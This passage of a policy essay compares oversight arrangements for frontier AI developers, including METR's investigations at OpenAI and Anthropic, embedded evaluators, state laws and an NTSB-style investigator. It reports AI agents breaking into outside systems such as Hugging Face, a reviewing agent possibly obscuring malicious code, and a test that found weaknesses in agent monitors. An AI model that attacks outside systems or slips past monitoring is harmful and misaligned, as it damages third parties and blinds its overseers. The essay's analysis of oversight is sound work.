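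Critics thought the team too small and the scope too narrow. Some said nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators again. METR's own standards support the complaint about scope. The day before it reached the agreement, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. METR thought this could take weeks or months. The team questioned nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and barred its own researchers from using it.

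In OpenAI's favour, it had planned for two days but invited the investigators back twice when they asked for more. It first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, they eventually received about 1,300. To check the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This gave them their own evidence that OpenAI had not withheld a large part of the record for the agreed period.

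Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). This was far too much for the investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data. Another summarised an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's systems but didn't make clear that it was malicious. METR found no case of deliberate lying but couldn't rule it out. With more time, or with models from another company, the team could have relied less on a system that might share the faults it was checking for.

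A footnote by METR is direct evidence that a company can influence a reviewer it doesn't pay. In it, METR candidly admits that its work depends on good relationships with companies. The investigators worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

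### Longer access at Anthropic

Anthropic promised METR more access for its investigation of the four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. According to Anthropic, METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. That permission could prevent a dispute like the one at OpenAI over how staff had dealt with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but it could still refuse an extension.

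METR's *Updates* listed no findings about these incidents as of 23 November 2026, though it also omits METR's report on OpenAI. By then, METR had published a separate investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. METR staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October and saw results from unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). From this work, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

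This investigation had far more time than the one at OpenAI, but readers can check less of it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. As a result, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. That is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but Anthropic could still show the evidence to a second reviewer, such as a government institute, who could then say whether it supports METR's conclusions.

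The access still let METR contradict Anthropic. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report with other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra as saying that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed already to have been crossed. Her opinion has no formal effect because Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

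An earlier review shows how a reviewer can limit a company's influence over the text. When METR (2026) found a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report inadequate, Anthropic planned changes and METR updated its review to account for them. METR published both versions of the review with a list of the differences, and promised another version if the final changes affected its opinion. Readers could therefore see what METR had thought before the company responded.

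### Evaluators who work inside

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its staff, models and records. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and in November the company named its first four assessors, including METR. McCandlish said METR's November report on Anthropic was separate from Anthropic's pledge.

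METR had already tried shorter versions of this. In March it reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and had found new weaknesses. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring also took three weeks. Permanent reviewers could also notice problems that a company hasn't recognised as incidents, such as the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May. They would still need the right to attend meetings and read alerts without asking first, and a way to report a danger if the company disagreed.

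Banks have long had government supervisors on their premises, with mixed results. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine its failures before the financial crisis. He found that its supervisors deferred too much to banks and were reluctant to speak up. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks. Evaluators who are embedded in a company by invitation have less protection than these supervisors, who worked for a public body with legal powers. Evaluation organisations should therefore probably rotate their embedded staff and have colleagues outside the company check their conclusions.

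### What the law requires

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission annual compliance audits from independent third parties and publish summaries. Each developer will hire its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did. A compliance audit also normally checks whether a company follows its rules, not whether the rules are good enough, so a developer could weaken its safety framework, follow the new version and still pass.

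AVERI, an auditing institute led by former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage, endorsed the Illinois bill. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which set out AVERI's approach, defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to non-public information. Developers may resist that access because they fear leaks, and evaluators don't want to reveal their tests to the developers. Google DeepMind researchers described a pilot in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so Google could not train its model to pass the tests.

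SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would let California approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would give a developer some protection in lawsuits over harm. If developers could choose between several bodies, those bodies might compete by being lenient, so the scheme would depend heavily on how strictly the state approved and removed them. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to join a public register and would let people report their misconduct. This would help customers and officials identify bad auditors, but the bill would not itself require anyone to have an audit.

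California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents, so a product engineer who noticed a danger might not be covered. A developer may not punish covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, but the company decides what to do about each report. The act does not list METR or other private evaluators among those to whom an employee can safely report.

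The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers still write their own risk assessments and carry out most of the tests. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market, so a research prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack might fall outside it.

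### How evaluators can be captured

A private evaluator can't work without access. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments, 19 of them done in partnership with companies. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could run without an invitation because the developers publish the weights. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped cooperating, METR could still test their public products, but it would lose access to the internal models and records that matter most for safety.

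Companies also depend on their reviewers. A company that dropped METR after a critical report would look as if it had something to hide, and Anthropic kept giving METR access after METR found Anthropic's February argument inadequate. That counts against strong capture. But public criticism doesn't reveal what reviewers left out, and a company with several respected evaluators to choose from could replace a strict one more quietly.

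METR has taken more care over money than over access. It says on its funding page that it relies on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, but uses "significant free tokens" from them. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments, raised over six months, so it should be able to survive without any single developer's credits. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to donations from some employees of AI laboratories, but not from senior decision-makers. METR now refuses donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. This rule is becoming more important as share sales make those employees rich and some of them pledge large sums to charity. Money that passes through a foundation or a pooled fund can be harder to trace.

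Public funding can create conflicts too. The UK AI Security Institute helps fund METR and plans to have it review the institute's own evaluation incident. METR may judge the incident fairly, but an evaluator with no financial tie to the institute would be a better choice, or could at least check METR's conclusions.

People also move between evaluators and developers. Brundage's years at OpenAI probably help him know what an auditor should ask for, and few people learn to assess frontier models without working closely with a developer. But a reviewer who hopes to work for the company has a reason to review it leniently. American law deals with a similar problem in financial auditing. An accounting firm generally may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. AI evaluators could adopt a similar waiting period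 and disclose any job discussions that take place during a review.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of the keys it uses to access public models and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators who want to see trade secrets need security strong enough to protect them. A developer should be able to require that security without also choosing which findings the public may read.

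### An accident investigator for AI

Some critics of the OpenAI investigation wanted reviewers to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after an aircraft accident. The idea predates the incident. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB, in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

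Congress funds the National Transportation Safety Board, and the president appoints its five members with the Senate's approval. The board can subpoena evidence. It lets manufacturers and airlines help with investigations because they understand the equipment, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and controls what participants may publish. In June 2024, it restricted Boeing's access to information about the panel that blew off a 737 MAX, because Boeing had discussed the investigation with reporters without permission. OpenAI, by contrast, controlled what the people investigating it could publish.

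The NTSB recommends changes, and the FAA decides whether to require them. The NTSB can't ground aircraft or make rules itself. This separation lets it criticise the regulator as well as the industry. After the 737 MAX crashes, it recommended that the FAA reconsider its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to several alarms at once. Courts can't use NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to resist its conclusions.

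An AI investigator would need more than the NTSB model provides. Air crashes are hard to hide, but one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for at least six months, so developers would have to monitor their systems and report what they found. They would also have to keep the models and logs in a form investigators could use. Major NTSB investigations often take a year or more, and a developer may replace its model several times in that period. An AI board would therefore need to publish urgent findings early. A public board can also come under political pressure. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

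An investigator arrives after something has gone wrong, so it could not replace audits or approval before release. But it could ask why managers had ignored a warning, even if the company didn't want that question included.

| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who sets the scope? | Who controls publication? | Who can stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's delegated certification | Boeing, with FAA approval since the 2020 reform | Boeing | The FAA | Boeing and the FAA | The FAA |
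| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors, with free credits from OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed the questions | METR, but OpenAI could redact | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic and METR by agreement | METR, but Anthropic redacted key evidence in November; no terms announced for the incidents | Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Depends on the evaluator; METR takes no payment | The agreement with the developer | The agreement with the developer | The developer |
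| Illinois SB 315 audits | The developer | The developer | State law | The developer must publish a summary | The developer; the audit itself stops nothing |
| California SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | The developer, from state-approved bodies | Probably the developer | The certifying body, under a state-approved plan | Mainly the certifying body | The developer, though it could lose its certification |
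| SB 53 whistleblowing | Employees come forward themselves | The developer, as employer | State law | The authority or manager who receives the report | The developer, unless an authority intervenes |
| European Commission | The Commission | Public funds | The Commission, within the AI Act | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | The Commission can seek a model's withdrawal from the EU market |
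| Investigator modelled on the NTSB | The government | Public funds | The investigator | The investigator | A separate regulator |
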